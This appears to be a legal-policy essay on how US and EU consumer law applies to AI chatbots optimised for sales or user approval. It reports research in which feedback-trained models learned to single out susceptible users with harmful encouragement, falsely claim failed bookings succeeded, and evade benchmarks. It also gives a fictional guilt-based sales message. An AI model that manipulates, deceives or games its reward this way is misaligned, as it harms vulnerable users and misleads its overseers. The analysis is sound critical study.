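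Javo's field test can't answer this question, because both AI agents in it gave customers the same disclosure, which did not concern training. An experiment to answer it also needs to test the complete conversation, not just the opening screen, because persuasion training could teach a model to undo the disclosure's effect. If users hesitate after reading that the assistant was trained to increase purchases, a reply such as "I only suggest what's right for you" may win some of them back, and a reward for sales would make that reply more common. The company can build the disclosure into the screen so that the model can't change it, but it also has to check what the model writes underneath.

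## How does the law protect people who are easier to mislead?

Courts and agencies usually judge an advertisement by its effect on an ordinary person. But children, sick people and others may believe claims that most readers would doubt, and a model that adapts its messages to each reader can learn to identify them. US and EU law have special rules for such groups. Regulators developed these rules for sellers who chose their audience themselves.

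### Ads aimed at a particular audience

When a seller aims an ad at a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. In its 1983 statement on deception, the FTC gives the example of a cure marketed to terminally ill people, who may be especially susceptible to exaggerated claims. The rule can also favour the seller. If a company advertises a prescription drug to doctors, the FTC takes their medical knowledge into account.

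The FTC based this rule on earlier cases. In *Ideal Toy* (1964), it adopted a hearing examiner's conclusion that deceptive claims aimed at children exploit people "unqualified by age or experience" to expect exaggeration. Alongside that case, it cites *Avalon Industries* (1974), in which the judge reasoned that an ordinary person expects a package's size to match the quantity inside. In *Travel King* (1975), sellers offered seriously ill people trips for an operation that did not exist. The FTC's complaint alleged that the sellers exploited the hopes of patients and their families, and that some patients might give up conventional treatment as a result.

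In *Porter & Dietsch* (1977), a case about a weight-loss product, the FTC reasoned that people who want to lose weight but hate dieting are especially drawn to promises of weight loss without dieting. A group can therefore be susceptible to one promise and still be careful about other purchases. *Heinz W. Kirchner* (1963), the source of the Danish pastry example, limits the rule. A seller is not liable merely because an "insignificant and unrepresentative segment" of the people it addresses misunderstands a claim.

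The FTC describes children, the elderly and the terminally ill only as examples of special audiences. Another group can qualify, depending on the facts, even if marketers do not already recognise it.

A user may reveal partway through a conversation with a chatbot that she is easier to mislead than most people. Suppose a customer tells a company's chatbot, which sells food supplements, that her chemotherapy has stopped working. Because the chatbot's next message goes only to her, the FTC would have good reason to judge it from the point of view of a seriously ill person, even though the company designed the service for the general public.

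### Vulnerable groups and the average consumer in Europe

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive contains a similar rule for traders who direct a practice at a particular group. Article 5(3) also covers practices that reach the general public but are likely to distort the economic behaviour only of a "clearly identifiable group" of consumers who are particularly vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". If the trader could reasonably be expected to foresee this effect, the court judges the practice from the viewpoint of the group's average member. A company that advertises a miracle cure to everyone therefore can't defend itself by showing that healthy readers wouldn't believe it.

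For everyone else, the standard is the average consumer. In *Compass Banca* (2024), an Italian court asked the EU Court of Justice whether this standard should account for research on irrational decisions.

The case concerned a bank that gave customers an optional insurance contract to sign at the same time as their loan. The insurance covered risks unrelated to the loan. Italy's competition authority found that many customers thought the two came as a single package, and fined the bank €4.7 million for an aggressive practice. It attributed the misunderstanding to framing, the tendency to draw different conclusions from the same information depending on how it is presented. It also considered the practice more serious because people who apply for loans often need money quickly.

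Hinrichs and De Hert (2025), in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, explain that the Court kept the average consumer as the standard but accepted that cognitive biases can impair that consumer's decisions. A bias's influence is not enough to make a practice unfair, and a national court must find it "duly established" that the practice materially distorted the average consumer's behaviour in the specific situation. Hinrichs and De Hert consider this a high threshold and expect courts in different countries to apply it differently.

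Companies that test their messages may produce the evidence this threshold requires. Suppose a lender randomly varies where customers see an offer of insurance, and 45 per cent buy it when it appears beside the loan but only 20 per cent when it appears on a later page. The test shows that the placement changed decisions. A regulator would still have to show that customers could no longer make an informed choice, perhaps by asking them whether they had believed the insurance was compulsory.

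### A chatbot that singled out susceptible users

A company that trains a model on readers' reactions may exploit a vulnerable group without deciding to. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developer had already trained to avoid harmful answers. Simulated users gave the model's replies a thumbs up or a thumbs down. After each round, the researchers trained the model to make approved replies more likely and disapproved replies less likely. The reward was for approval rather than purchases, but like a reward based only on sales, it did not depend on how the model obtained the reaction.

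In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by drugs, violence or theft. Most approved of sound advice, but a small group, whom the researchers called "gameable", approved when the chatbot encouraged them to give in. The chatbot received notes on each user's background, which implied that gameable users were gullible or overly dependent on it and that the others were independent.

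When only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while still treating the other 98 per cent appropriately, although nobody had instructed it to distinguish between them. This also happened when the notes did not describe the gameable users as gullible, so the model could evidently use other cues.

The invented figures below illustrate why such a small group can affect training.

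| What the chatbot does | Approval among the 98% | Approval among the 2% | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 80% | 20% | 78.8% |
| Encourages everyone | 10% | 90% | 11.6% |
| Encourages only the 2% | 80% | 90% | 80.2% |

Encouraging everyone would lose far more approval than it gained. Encouraging only the susceptible users gives the highest score, however small the group, if the model can recognise them. A company that monitored only overall approval would see it rise by 1.4 percentage points and might take this for an improvement.

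Standard benchmarks did not reveal the problem. When 2 per cent of users were gameable, the trained model scored about the same as the original for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Williams and colleagues also added conventional safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data. This improved the models' benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful advice.

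Filtering the training data with another language model worked better in some settings. In a travel-booking test, the original training had taught the model to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. With the filter, the model stopped making this claim but learned to talk users out of travelling, for instance by mentioning bad weather. A company that removed only false statements could still have a model that steers users in this way.

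The study's main weakness is that it had no real users. The researchers decided how gameable users would react and supplied notes that made them recognisable. Real customers might be harder to tell apart, but a company that stores past conversations and purchases may know more about its customers than these notes contained. Harmful behaviour also increased when the team trained Google's Gemma 2 models, so the problem was not specific to Llama.

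### Was the message directed at them?

Suppose a model rewarded for purchases during training sells a supplement to a million people. It describes the product accurately to 980,000 of them. It tells the other 20,000, whose messages suggest a long illness and few friends, that the supplement has helped patients whose doctors had given up on them. Nobody at the company identified this group or asked for the claim.

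The FTC's 1983 statement describes the target-audience rule in two ways, which could lead to different answers about whether the company directed the message at these people. The summary applies the rule when a practice "affects or is directed primarily to a particular group", which would include this case. The fuller discussion refers to practices "targeted to a specific audience", and the company could argue that targeting requires a person to choose the audience. That defence would be weak, because deception does not require intent and the company's system sent the claim only to these people. But the older cases involved products with an obvious audience, so they do not settle the question.

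*Kirchner* measures misunderstanding among the people whom the seller addressed. If 12,000 of the 20,000 people who were sent this claim believe it, the company has misled 60 per cent of them, far more than the percentages that supported early findings of deception. The company might also argue that 12,000 people are only 1.2 per cent of its customers, less than the 1.4 per cent that the FTC found insufficient in one of its early cases, but that figure counts customers who were never sent the claim.

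Under article 5(3), the company could object that the group was neither clearly identifiable nor foreseeable. The objection that it wasn't clearly identifiable has some merit if the group exists only as a pattern in the model's internal calculations. But the company could look for such patterns by testing the model on pairs of customers who differ in one respect, such as age, illness or debt, and comparing its replies. Williams and colleagues ran a similar test with two almost identical users, and the model responded differently to them.

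How much a company should foresee depends on what it sells. A seller of health supplements can expect sick people among its customers, and a lender can expect people in financial trouble. It would be less reasonable to expect either company to predict that its model would exploit people who write in short sentences after midnight. But once such a pattern appears in a company's records, it can no longer call the effect unforeseeable.

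The vulnerable group must also be defined without reference to who was misled. If a regulator defined it as everyone who believed the false impression, any ad that confused even one reader would count as misleading the whole group. A court could instead use age, illness, debt or recent bereavement, which it can assess without knowing whom the ad misled.

### Many audiences, each with its own message

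Personalisation adds a difficulty, because thousands of customers may each receive a different message. The law professor Lauren Willis argues in *Deception by Design* that digital marketing addresses ever narrower groups instead of a common reasonable consumer. In Bloomberg Law's *AI, E-Commerce Test Limits of the Reasonable Consumer Standard* (2026), she describes businesses "deceiving all these little groups in slightly different ways".

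This makes copy tests much harder. If a message went to a group that makes up 2 per cent of the public, a random sample of 200 people would include only about four of its members. Researchers could recruit more if they knew how to identify the group, but Willis points out that these groups are often unintuitive. A message may also work because it reached someone just after an argument or a job rejection, and people who read it in a research office are not in that situation. Willis fears that these problems of proof could make online deception practically immune from the law.

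Personalisation causes more trouble with hints and omissions, whose meaning depends on what the reader already believes, than with express claims. If a model invents a discount, the claim is false whoever reads it, and regulators can usually presume that it matters to buyers. Investigators could also start from the claims instead of the readers. If 5,000 different messages all suggest that a supplement treats cancer, a regulator can challenge that claim without defining a separate reasonable consumer for each message. It would need the company's records to find the pattern, since each customer sees only one message.

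### Is everyone vulnerable?

Some European scholars would stop dividing consumers into an average majority and a few vulnerable groups. Natali Helberger and colleagues developed this approach in 2022 and called it "digital vulnerability". On this view, as Hinrichs and De Hert explain, everyone is vulnerable, especially in digital markets, where companies can design services that detect people's weaknesses, amplify them or create new ones.

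*AI and consumer manipulation* (Galli, 2020) describes how reinforcement learning on a customer's clicks can exploit that customer's weaknesses. The company needs no theory about those weaknesses, because the system can discover by trial and error what works. Galli also cites research in which software estimated people's personality, mood or stress from their writing and social media profiles. Someone who compares prices carefully in the morning may buy on impulse late at night, and a system with enough data could learn to make its offers then.

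One objection is that treating everyone as vulnerable leaves courts without a standard. A judge would have no ordinary person to measure an ad against, and almost any successful sale could count as exploitation. A shop that puts umbrellas by the door when it rains profits from its customers' situation, but few people would want to ban that.

A more workable version would keep the reasonable or average consumer but place that person in the situation the seller used. A court would ask how an ordinary borrower who needs money by Friday would understand a loan offer, without deciding whether borrowers are a vulnerable group. *Compass Banca* leaves some room for this because national courts must examine the circumstances of each case. However, the Court did not endorse universal vulnerability, and it would still require proof of distortion. The EU's AI Act also bans some AI systems that exploit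 vulnerabilities, if its own conditions are met.

### The attorneys general and the FTC turn to chatbots

American regulators have begun to apply consumer protection law to chatbots that please users at the users' expense. In a letter dated 9 December 2025, attorneys general from 42 states and territories, including the District of Columbia, warned 13 AI companies that "sycophantic" and "delusional" outputs might violate state laws (Attorneys General, 2025). The companies included OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. The attorneys general defined a delusional output as one that is false or likely to mislead the user, which is close to the FTC's test for deception. They also included outputs in which a chatbot presents itself as human-like.

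In their letter, the attorneys general criticise a training method much like the one Williams and colleagues studied. They say that giving too much weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can teach a model to confirm people's doubts, fuel their anger or encourage impulsive acts, even if the developer doesn't intend this. They cite OpenAI's own account of a sycophancy problem in 2025. The letter has no legal force of its own, but a recipient would now find it harder to argue that such effects were unforeseeable.

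The attorneys general list deaths and other harms among children, elderly people and people with mental illness, and say that chatbots have also harmed people "without prior vulnerabilities". This fits the idea of digital vulnerability better than it fits a fixed list of protected groups. Their 16 demands include safety tests before release, warnings that remain visible while users type, and independent audits. They also ask companies to separate revenue optimisation from decisions about model safety, and to commit to the changes by 16 January 2026.

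Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and that month a coalition of attorneys general asked the company for documents, as Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI is facing investigation from a group of state attorneys general*. On 14 October, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits. Five of the eight had signed the December letter, as had Florida. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous medical advice. OpenAI replied that it has strong protections for young users, including parental controls. Although the suits do not concern advertisements, they rely on state consumer protection laws, so they may test how far those laws apply to a chatbot's design.

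The FTC has so far mostly gathered information about companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. In September 2025 it voted 3–0 to order seven companies to answer questions about these chatbots. Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* (2025) lists the recipients as Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The agency was concerned that children and teenagers might form emotional bonds with chatbots that imitate people. The orders are for a study and do not accuse the companies of breaking the law.

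In June 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that the study would inform the agency's enforcement strategy (Miller and Swift, 2026, *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says*). The FTC had not published its findings at the time and does not appear to have done so since. On 30 September it confirmed a broader investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over risks to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*.

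The companion study could help determine foreseeability. The FTC said in the resolution authorising the study that it would examine how companies test for negative effects before and after releasing a chatbot. If a company's own tests showed that its model treated lonely or very young users differently, the company could hardly claim later that nobody had identified the group.

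## Can the law limit persuasive pressure that contains no falsehood?

Deception law does not cover a seller who pressures customers using only true statements that leave no false impression. A model rewarded for purchases can learn to do this through urgency, guilt, flattery or insistence. Suppose a sales chatbot sells to 10 per cent of customers with its first offer. If it asks the others again and 4 per cent give in, it sells to 13.6 per cent in total, and the irritation of everyone else doesn't affect the reward. In the Old Bailey experiment, telling the juror what to conclude was among the tactics most strongly associated with larger shifts in belief.

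A fictional case can show how far other laws go. A tutoring company sells a maths course through a chatbot that it trained on purchases. A mother tells the chatbot that her son has failed an exam and that she feels she has let him down. She declines the course twice. The chatbot then writes:

"You're obviously a parent who puts her son first. The $300 discount ends at midnight, and there are two places left. You told me you felt you'd let him down. Shall I book the course for $900?"

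Suppose the deadline and the two places are real, the course works as well as the company claims, and the message leaves no false impression. The message is then not deceptive, but the mother buys the course and regrets it the next day.

### The American unfairness test

Since 1994 the FTC Act has defined an unfair practice as one that causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The test comes from the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, which gives the example of a seller who takes a home appliance apart for "inspection" and won't reassemble it until the customer signs a service contract.

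The test is narrow partly because of a political defeat. In 1978 the FTC proposed restricting television advertising to young children, partly on the ground that it was unfair. Congress responded in 1980 by barring the FTC from basing such a rule on unfairness. In its policy statement that year, the FTC said that emotional harm alone would not ordinarily make a practice unfair.

The agency has since applied the test to manipulative interfaces, often called dark patterns. In 2022 it accused Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, of arranging buttons so that players could buy items by accident, for example while trying to wake the game from sleep mode. Epic agreed to pay $245 million. The FTC also alleged unfairness in a case over Prime subscriptions that Amazon settled for $2.5 billion in 2025. In both cases, it alleged that the company had charged people who had not knowingly agreed to pay.

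The mother did agree, so the tutoring message would probably pass. She received a working course at the stated price, so it is hard to call the $900 an injury, and she could have closed the window. The result could change if the chatbot treated a vague reply as consent, or if the company made it hard to leave the conversation without buying.

The FTC's Cooling-Off Rule, adopted in 1972, deals with sales pressure without having to define it, by letting customers cancel many door-to-door sales within three business days. It does not cover sales made entirely online, so it wouldn't help the mother. In the EU, consumers can generally withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days, with some exceptions.

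### Aggressive practices in the European Union

European law addresses pressure more directly. Under article 8 of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a practice is aggressive if it uses harassment, coercion or undue influence, significantly impairs the average consumer's freedom of choice, and leads to a decision the consumer would not otherwise have made. The practice only has to be likely to have these effects. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power to pressure consumers in a way that significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision.

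Article 9 lists what courts should consider, including the timing and persistence of the practice, threatening or abusive language, and obstacles to cancelling or switching. Courts should also consider whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement. The directive's annex bans some forms of pressure outright. For example, a seller may not tell customers that the seller's job or livelihood is at risk if they don't buy, even if this is true.

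In *Orange Polska* (2019), the EU Court of Justice considered a telephone company that had customers sign contracts while a courier waited at the door. The Court held that this was not aggressive in itself but could become so if the courier added pressure, for instance by warning that a delay would mean worse terms or that an unsigned contract could hurt the courier's evaluation at work.

The tutoring message is more likely to be found unlawful here than under the American test. The chatbot persisted after two refusals, warned of a higher price, and used a painful remark the mother had made. The company could reply that it had no power over her, since she could buy tutoring elsewhere, and that a failed exam is not serious enough to impair a parent's judgement. A court could decide either way. If she had mentioned her son's recent cancer diagnosis instead, the case against the company would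 be much stronger.

### Article 5 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative systems since February 2025. The ban in article 5(1)(a) covers selling, supplying or using an AI system that meets all of these conditions, set out in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to one they would not otherwise have made.
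3. The resulting behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Although the word "purposefully" suggests that someone must intend the manipulation, the European Commission's February 2025 guidelines interpret it more broadly. The law firm Stevens & Bolton explains that the system itself can use manipulative techniques even if no person designed or used it for that purpose. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, notes an exception for incidental effects where the company took appropriate preventive measures. A company that rewarded its model only for sales would struggle to call the resulting pressure incidental. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU Court of Justice has the final say, as the Commission acknowledges in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

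The guidelines describe manipulative techniques as exploiting cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or circumstances that make people easier to influence. Using the mother's guilt might qualify. The guidelines also protect "lawful persuasion". DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, quotes their definition, which includes appeals to emotion as long as the system "explains the AI System's objectives and functioning". The tutoring chatbot never told the mother that the company had trained it to increase purchases, so the company could not easily rely on this protection.

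The message would still probably be lawful because the harm is too small. The Future of Privacy Forum lists severity, scale, duration, reversibility and the person's vulnerability among the factors that determine whether harm is significant. Losing $900 on a working course, with a right to withdraw, is unlikely to be significant, but the harm could be if a chatbot talked thousands of people into ruinous loans.

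Article 5(1)(b) separately bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again if they distort behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. The guidelines' examples include a therapy chatbot that influences people with cognitive disabilities to buy expensive medical products, and a system that targets people in poor neighbourhoods with ads for predatory financial products. The article's list of vulnerabilities does not include parental guilt, loneliness or grief, but a system that exploits them can still fall under article 5(1)(a).

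Fines for violations can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission concludes in its guidelines that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are high. It also expects consumer law to apply alongside the bans, so a system that is legal under article 5 can still break the rules on aggressive practices.

The Act also matters for training. Inside Privacy reports that developers may experiment with manipulative techniques before they put a system on the market. But the Act's exclusion for research and development does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A company can therefore train a persuasive model on simulated customers without breaching article 5, but it cannot claim the exclusion for training on live sales.

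### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The Digital Fairness Act would apply more easily to the tutoring message. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) keeps the existing rules on aggressive practices. Article 10 would add a general ban on online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, and a blacklist of ten practices that are always illegal. Domínguez de Olazábal's *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) says these include repeated attempts to make people reverse their decisions. Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) also mentions false low-stock claims, pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups.

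Asking the mother a third time looks like an attempt to reverse her decision. If the blacklist covers what a chatbot writes as well as the buttons and menus around it, a regulator would not have to prove that the message distorted her choice. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission could itself add patterns to the list, and could fine companies up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover for certain large cross-border violations. The law is still only a proposal, and its rules would apply 12 months after it enters into force.

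The proposal also redefines vulnerability to include "any specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that personal circumstances, as well as age or disability, can make consumers vulnerable. They note that continuing to use a service would count as a commercial decision. A companion chatbot that made users feel guilty about logging off could therefore break the rules without selling them anything.

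The Commission left out some stronger measures. Its impact assessment favoured a ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities in general, but the article on personalised advertising contains no such ban. EDRi (2026), a European digital-rights group, had asked for a ban on emotionally manipulative framing, but the blacklisted practices that Domínguez de Olazábal and Stanciuc describe are more specific. The main requirement for features that encourage compulsive use, including some AI interactions, is an off switch. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for EDRi, objects that this leaves users to protect themselves from techniques that companies test and profit from.

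### Can anyone define manipulation?

A general ban on manipulation requires a way to distinguish it from ordinary persuasion, and researchers have not agreed on one. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers an influence manipulative if it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity to reflect and deliberate.

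These definitions give different answers for the tutoring message. The deadline and the appeal to guilt are visible, so the message does not clearly count as hidden influence. But the mother can't see that the model learned to appeal to guilt because doing so sells courses to parents like her. Under Sunstein's test, the message is probably manipulative because it discourages her from thinking it over, but the test also covers catchy jingles and many perfume ads.

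Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, combine four features to describe manipulation: incentives, intent, covertness and harm (summarised in El-Sayed and Brown, 2024). They argue that a system can learn to manipulate even if its designers did not intend it, because manipulation is one way to obtain more clicks, approval or viewing time. In persuasion training, the incentive is easy to prove because it is written into the reward, but intent and covertness are much harder to establish.

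A legislature can avoid some of this difficulty by banning specific conduct, as the EU does in its blacklists. Companies can understand a rule against making a third offer more easily than a rule against manipulation. But training could replace the banned tactic with another. If the company penalises the chatbot for repeating an offer after two refusals, the reward will favour the next most effective tactic, such as asking what would make the customer feel better about her son's exam. A general rule is therefore useful for covering tactics that the specific bans miss, even if its boundaries are unclear.

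### Calo and Hurwitz on regulating influence

The law professor Ryan Calo made an influential case for regulation in *Digital Market Manipulation* (2014). He built on 1999 work by Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar, who argued that competition pushes companies to exploit consumers' irrational tendencies, because those that refuse lose sales to competitors. Calo argued that digital commerce makes this exploitation much more effective because companies record what customers do, design every part of the interaction, and can reach people at any hour. A shop could learn when someone trying to eat less is most likely to give in, and send a doughnut offer at that moment.

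Calo identified harm to people's finances, privacy and autonomy. Customers may spend more than they otherwise would, companies collect personal information to find customers' weaknesses, and customers lose some control over their choices. Instead of relying only on new prohibitions, he suggested that companies set up review boards for experiments on consumers, like those universities use for research on people, and offer a paid version of their services so that they have less reason to exploit users.

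Gus Hurwitz, also a law professor, argued for more caution in *Designing a Pattern, Darkly* (2020). Even good designs influence behaviour, and the same feature can help one customer and hurt another. A fast checkout saves time for people who know what they want but encourages others to buy on impulse. Hurwitz accepted that some dark patterns are harmful, but thought that the FTC's existing powers over deception and unfairness were well suited to the worst of them, and that a broad new law could discourage useful designs.

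The Epic and Amazon cases support Hurwitz, because the FTC could act without a new definition of manipulation. The FTC's existing powers work less well against the tutoring message, since the customer understands what she is buying and agrees to it. One could reasonably think the law should leave her decision alone, because salespeople have always flattered customers and mentioned deadlines, and most adults can resist.

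Calo's argument is stronger when a model adapts its pressure to each person, as the therapy chatbot in Williams and colleagues' experiment learned to do. A human salesperson may do something similar, but cannot test thousands of approaches on millions of people. That is a good reason to restrict the use of distress that a customer reveals in conversation, but a weaker reason to restrict flattery or real deadlines that everyone sees.

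### The constitutional limit on restricting true statements

In the United States, a rule against truthful sales pressure would also have to satisfy the First Amendment. Under *Central Hudson*, the state would need a substantial interest, a rule that directly advances it, and a close fit between the two. Later cases require only a reasonable fit, not the least restrictive option.

The tutoring message is truthful and promotes a lawful product, so it is protected. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using records of doctors' prescriptions in marketing without the doctors' consent. The companies used the records to tailor sales pitches that Vermont considered too influential. The Court wrote that "the fear that speech might persuade provides no lawful basis for quieting it".

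A ban on training models to make true statements more persuasive would have much the same problem. It would also cover harmless improvements, such as the clearer product titles that may have helped Alibaba's model win clicks. A state could argue that training is a technical process, not speech, but the Court rejected a similar argument from Vermont about the sale and use of data. A rule that applied only to models used for marketing would be especially vulnerable.

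The Court has been more willing to allow limits on in-person pressure. In *Ohralik v. Ohio State Bar Association* (1978), it upheld the punishment of a lawyer who sought business from two young accident victims, one of them in hospital. It reasoned that face-to-face solicitation can demand an immediate answer and leave no time for reflection. Ten years later, in *Shapero v. Kentucky Bar Association*, it protected lawyers' letters to people with known legal problems, because a reader can put a letter away or discard it.

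A sales chatbot falls between the two. The mother can close the chat window as easily as she can discard a letter, but the chatbot answers her objections and asks for a decision before midnight. A state would have the best chance of defending a rule that targets those features, such as a ban on further offers once a customer has refused. In 2004 a federal appeals court upheld the national do-not-call registry under *Central Hudson*, partly because the registry blocked sales calls only to people who had chosen not to receive them.

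Evidence of harm would also matter. In *Florida Bar v. Went For It* (1995), the Court upheld a 30-day ban on lawyers' letters to accident victims after the Florida Bar presented surveys and complaints. Two years earlier, in *Edenfield v. Fane*, Florida had lost a case over accountants' sales visits because it had no comparable evidence. Chatbot companies' own tests could provide such evidence. Suppose a second offer raises sales from 100 to 136 per thousand customers, and cancellations rise from 10 to 34. Additional cancellations would then offset two-thirds of the additional sales, suggesting that many customers had bought something they did not want.

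## Whose intent counts when no person chose the words?

Suppose a lender trains a model on clicks, and the model begins to send customers messages that describe loan approval as "guaranteed", although the lender refuses 30 per cent of applicants. No employee wrote the word, asked for it or read it before customers did. The FTC can still order the lender to stop, because deception under Section 5 doesn't require intent. Whether the lender must also pay a penalty or refund its customers can depend on what someone knew or should have known. A company's tests can show what it knew, as well as how customers reacted. A conviction for fraud depends on what someone intended.

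### Where a mental state matters

European law also separates stopping a practice from punishing it. Article 11 of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive requires member states to let courts or authorities prohibit an unfair practice without proof of intention or negligence. Knowledge can still matter in cases about aggressive selling.

The table compares the main US rules with the European one. The last column gives an estimate of how much harder a legal claim becomes when a model generated the words.

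| Claim or remedy | Mental state the law requires | Added difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| FTC order to stop, or injunction, under Section 5 | None | None |
| Order to stop under the EU directive | None | None |
| FTC civil penalty for breaking an order against the same company | None, though good faith can reduce the amount | Little |
| FTC civil penalty for breaking an FTC rule | Actual knowledge that the rule forbids the conduct, or knowledge that the circumstances fairly imply | Some |
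| FTC civil penalty for conduct the agency has condemned in a case against another company | Actual knowledge that the conduct is unlawful | Great |
| Refunds under section 19 after an administrative order | A reasonable person would have known that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent | Some |
| Money from an individual manager | Knowledge, reckless indifference, or deliberate avoidance of the truth | Great |
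| Lanham Act suit by a competitor | None, but intent to mislead can replace survey evidence | Some, for implied claims |
| State consumer protection statute | Usually none, but a few states require knowledge or intent | Depends on the state |
| Tort of deceit | Knowledge or recklessness | Great |
| Federal mail or wire fraud | Intent to defraud | Very great |

The FTC may be able to use records that no employee read to meet the tests for refunds and for rule violations. Anyone who compared the lender's messages with its refusals would have seen that approval was not guaranteed. The refund test, in Section 19, has become more important since the Supreme Court closed an easier route to refunds in 2021. Actual knowledge and intent are harder to prove, because the plaintiff normally has to find a person who had them.

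### Laws about meaning, purpose and effect

In *Meaning, Purpose, and Cause in the Law of Deception*, Klass (2012) offers an explanation of why intent matters more in some laws against deception than in others. He sorts these laws by how they identify the wrong.

Some laws, such as the tort of deceit, concern what a statement meant and whether it was true. Under these laws, the speaker's state of mind mainly determines the consequences. Between the parties to a contract, a deliberate or reckless falsehood can lead to punitive damages, a negligent one to compensation, and an innocent one to cancellation of the contract.

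A model's sentence can be false in this sense even if nobody meant anything by it. Klass, drawing on the philosopher Paul Grice, holds that meaning depends on the intention a reasonable listener would attribute to the speaker, whatever the speaker intended. In one case he discusses, a buyer repeatedly asked Texaco about leaks at an oil storage site, and Texaco disclosed one leak but not others. A federal appeals court held that this answer could imply that Texaco knew of no others. A court could interpret a chatbot's answer to the same question the same way.

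Other laws prohibit an act only when it is done for a particular purpose. In an English case from 1813, a seller kept a ship afloat so that the buyer would not see its rotten hull. Klass points out that a seller who left the ship in the water only because the dry dock was full would not be liable for concealment.

Federal regulations also define bait advertising by its purpose, as an "insincere offer" meant to switch customers to a different product. Suppose a shop's model learns to advertise a $99 vacuum cleaner and then talk most people who ask about it into buying a $249 one, because that sequence earns the most. The customers have much the same experience as victims of a bait-and-switch, but nobody made an insincere offer. If the model also said nothing false, a law based on purpose may not prohibit what it did.

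Klass's remaining category covers laws based on predicted effects. In New York, a company can use a printed consumer contract as evidence only if the type is legible and at least 8 points, because people are less likely to read small print. The FTC tested two mortgage disclosure forms on about 800 recent borrowers to see which they understood better. Neither the rule nor the test depends on whether anyone lied or meant to confuse people.

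Judging an ad by its effects suits an optimised system best, since training also selects wording by its effects. A regulator would still need copy tests or something similar to find out what readers came to believe. The FTC's test for deception considers both an ad's meaning and its predicted effect, which is why Section 5 works better than fraud law for machine-written ads.

The Lanham Act draws on all three approaches. Courts treat a literally false ad as unlawful whatever the advertiser's state of mind, and they usually want survey evidence that an implied claim misled people. But if the advertiser intended to mislead people, courts may presume that it did. A competitor who sues over a model's wording may find no such intention, and would then have to pay for a survey.

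### What Credit Karma's tests revealed

The FTC has already used a company's optimisation records as evidence of what the company knew, although in that case people had written the words. Credit Karma offers free tools for monitoring credit scores and recommends other companies' credit cards to its members. It had collected more than 2,500 data points on each member. According to the FTC's complaint in *In the Matter of Credit Karma, LLC* (2022), the company told members that they were "pre-approved" for particular cards from February 2018 to April 2021.

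The card companies had not approved them. For many offers, they refused almost a third of the members who applied. Each application also triggered a check that could lower the applicant's credit score, so a refusal could leave someone worse off.

Credit Karma ran A/B tests comparing "pre-approved" with a claim that the member had "excellent" odds of approval. "Pre-approved" drew more clicks (the number is redacted in the public complaint), and an internal document attributed the increase to the certainty the phrase conveyed. In its training materials, the company told customer service staff to expect people to ask how they could have been "declined for a pre-approved credit card offer". Support staff conceded to one angry customer that "pre-approved" ought to mean what it says.

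Some emails qualified the claim. One stated that 90 per cent of pre-approved applicants got the card, but the FTC alleged that this was false too. Others had a footnote more than 20 lines below the first "Apply now" link.

In its single count, the FTC alleged only that the claims were false, misleading or unsubstantiated, not that the company knew this. But the evidence that it knew made the claim hard to explain as a mistake, and would have helped the agency obtain refunds under section 19 if the case had continued. The FTC (2022) announced that Credit Karma would pay $3 million for consumers. The final order in *In the Matter of Credit Karma, LLC*, issued in January 2023, records that the company neither admitted nor denied the allegations, so no court has decided whether the tests proved knowledge.

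The higher click rate alone probably didn't show that Credit Karma knew the phrase misled people. It showed that the phrase attracted people, which an accurate offer of a discount also does. The evidence that Credit Karma knew came from the refusals, the complaints and the internal explanation of why the phrase worked.

### Would a reward log prove the same thing?

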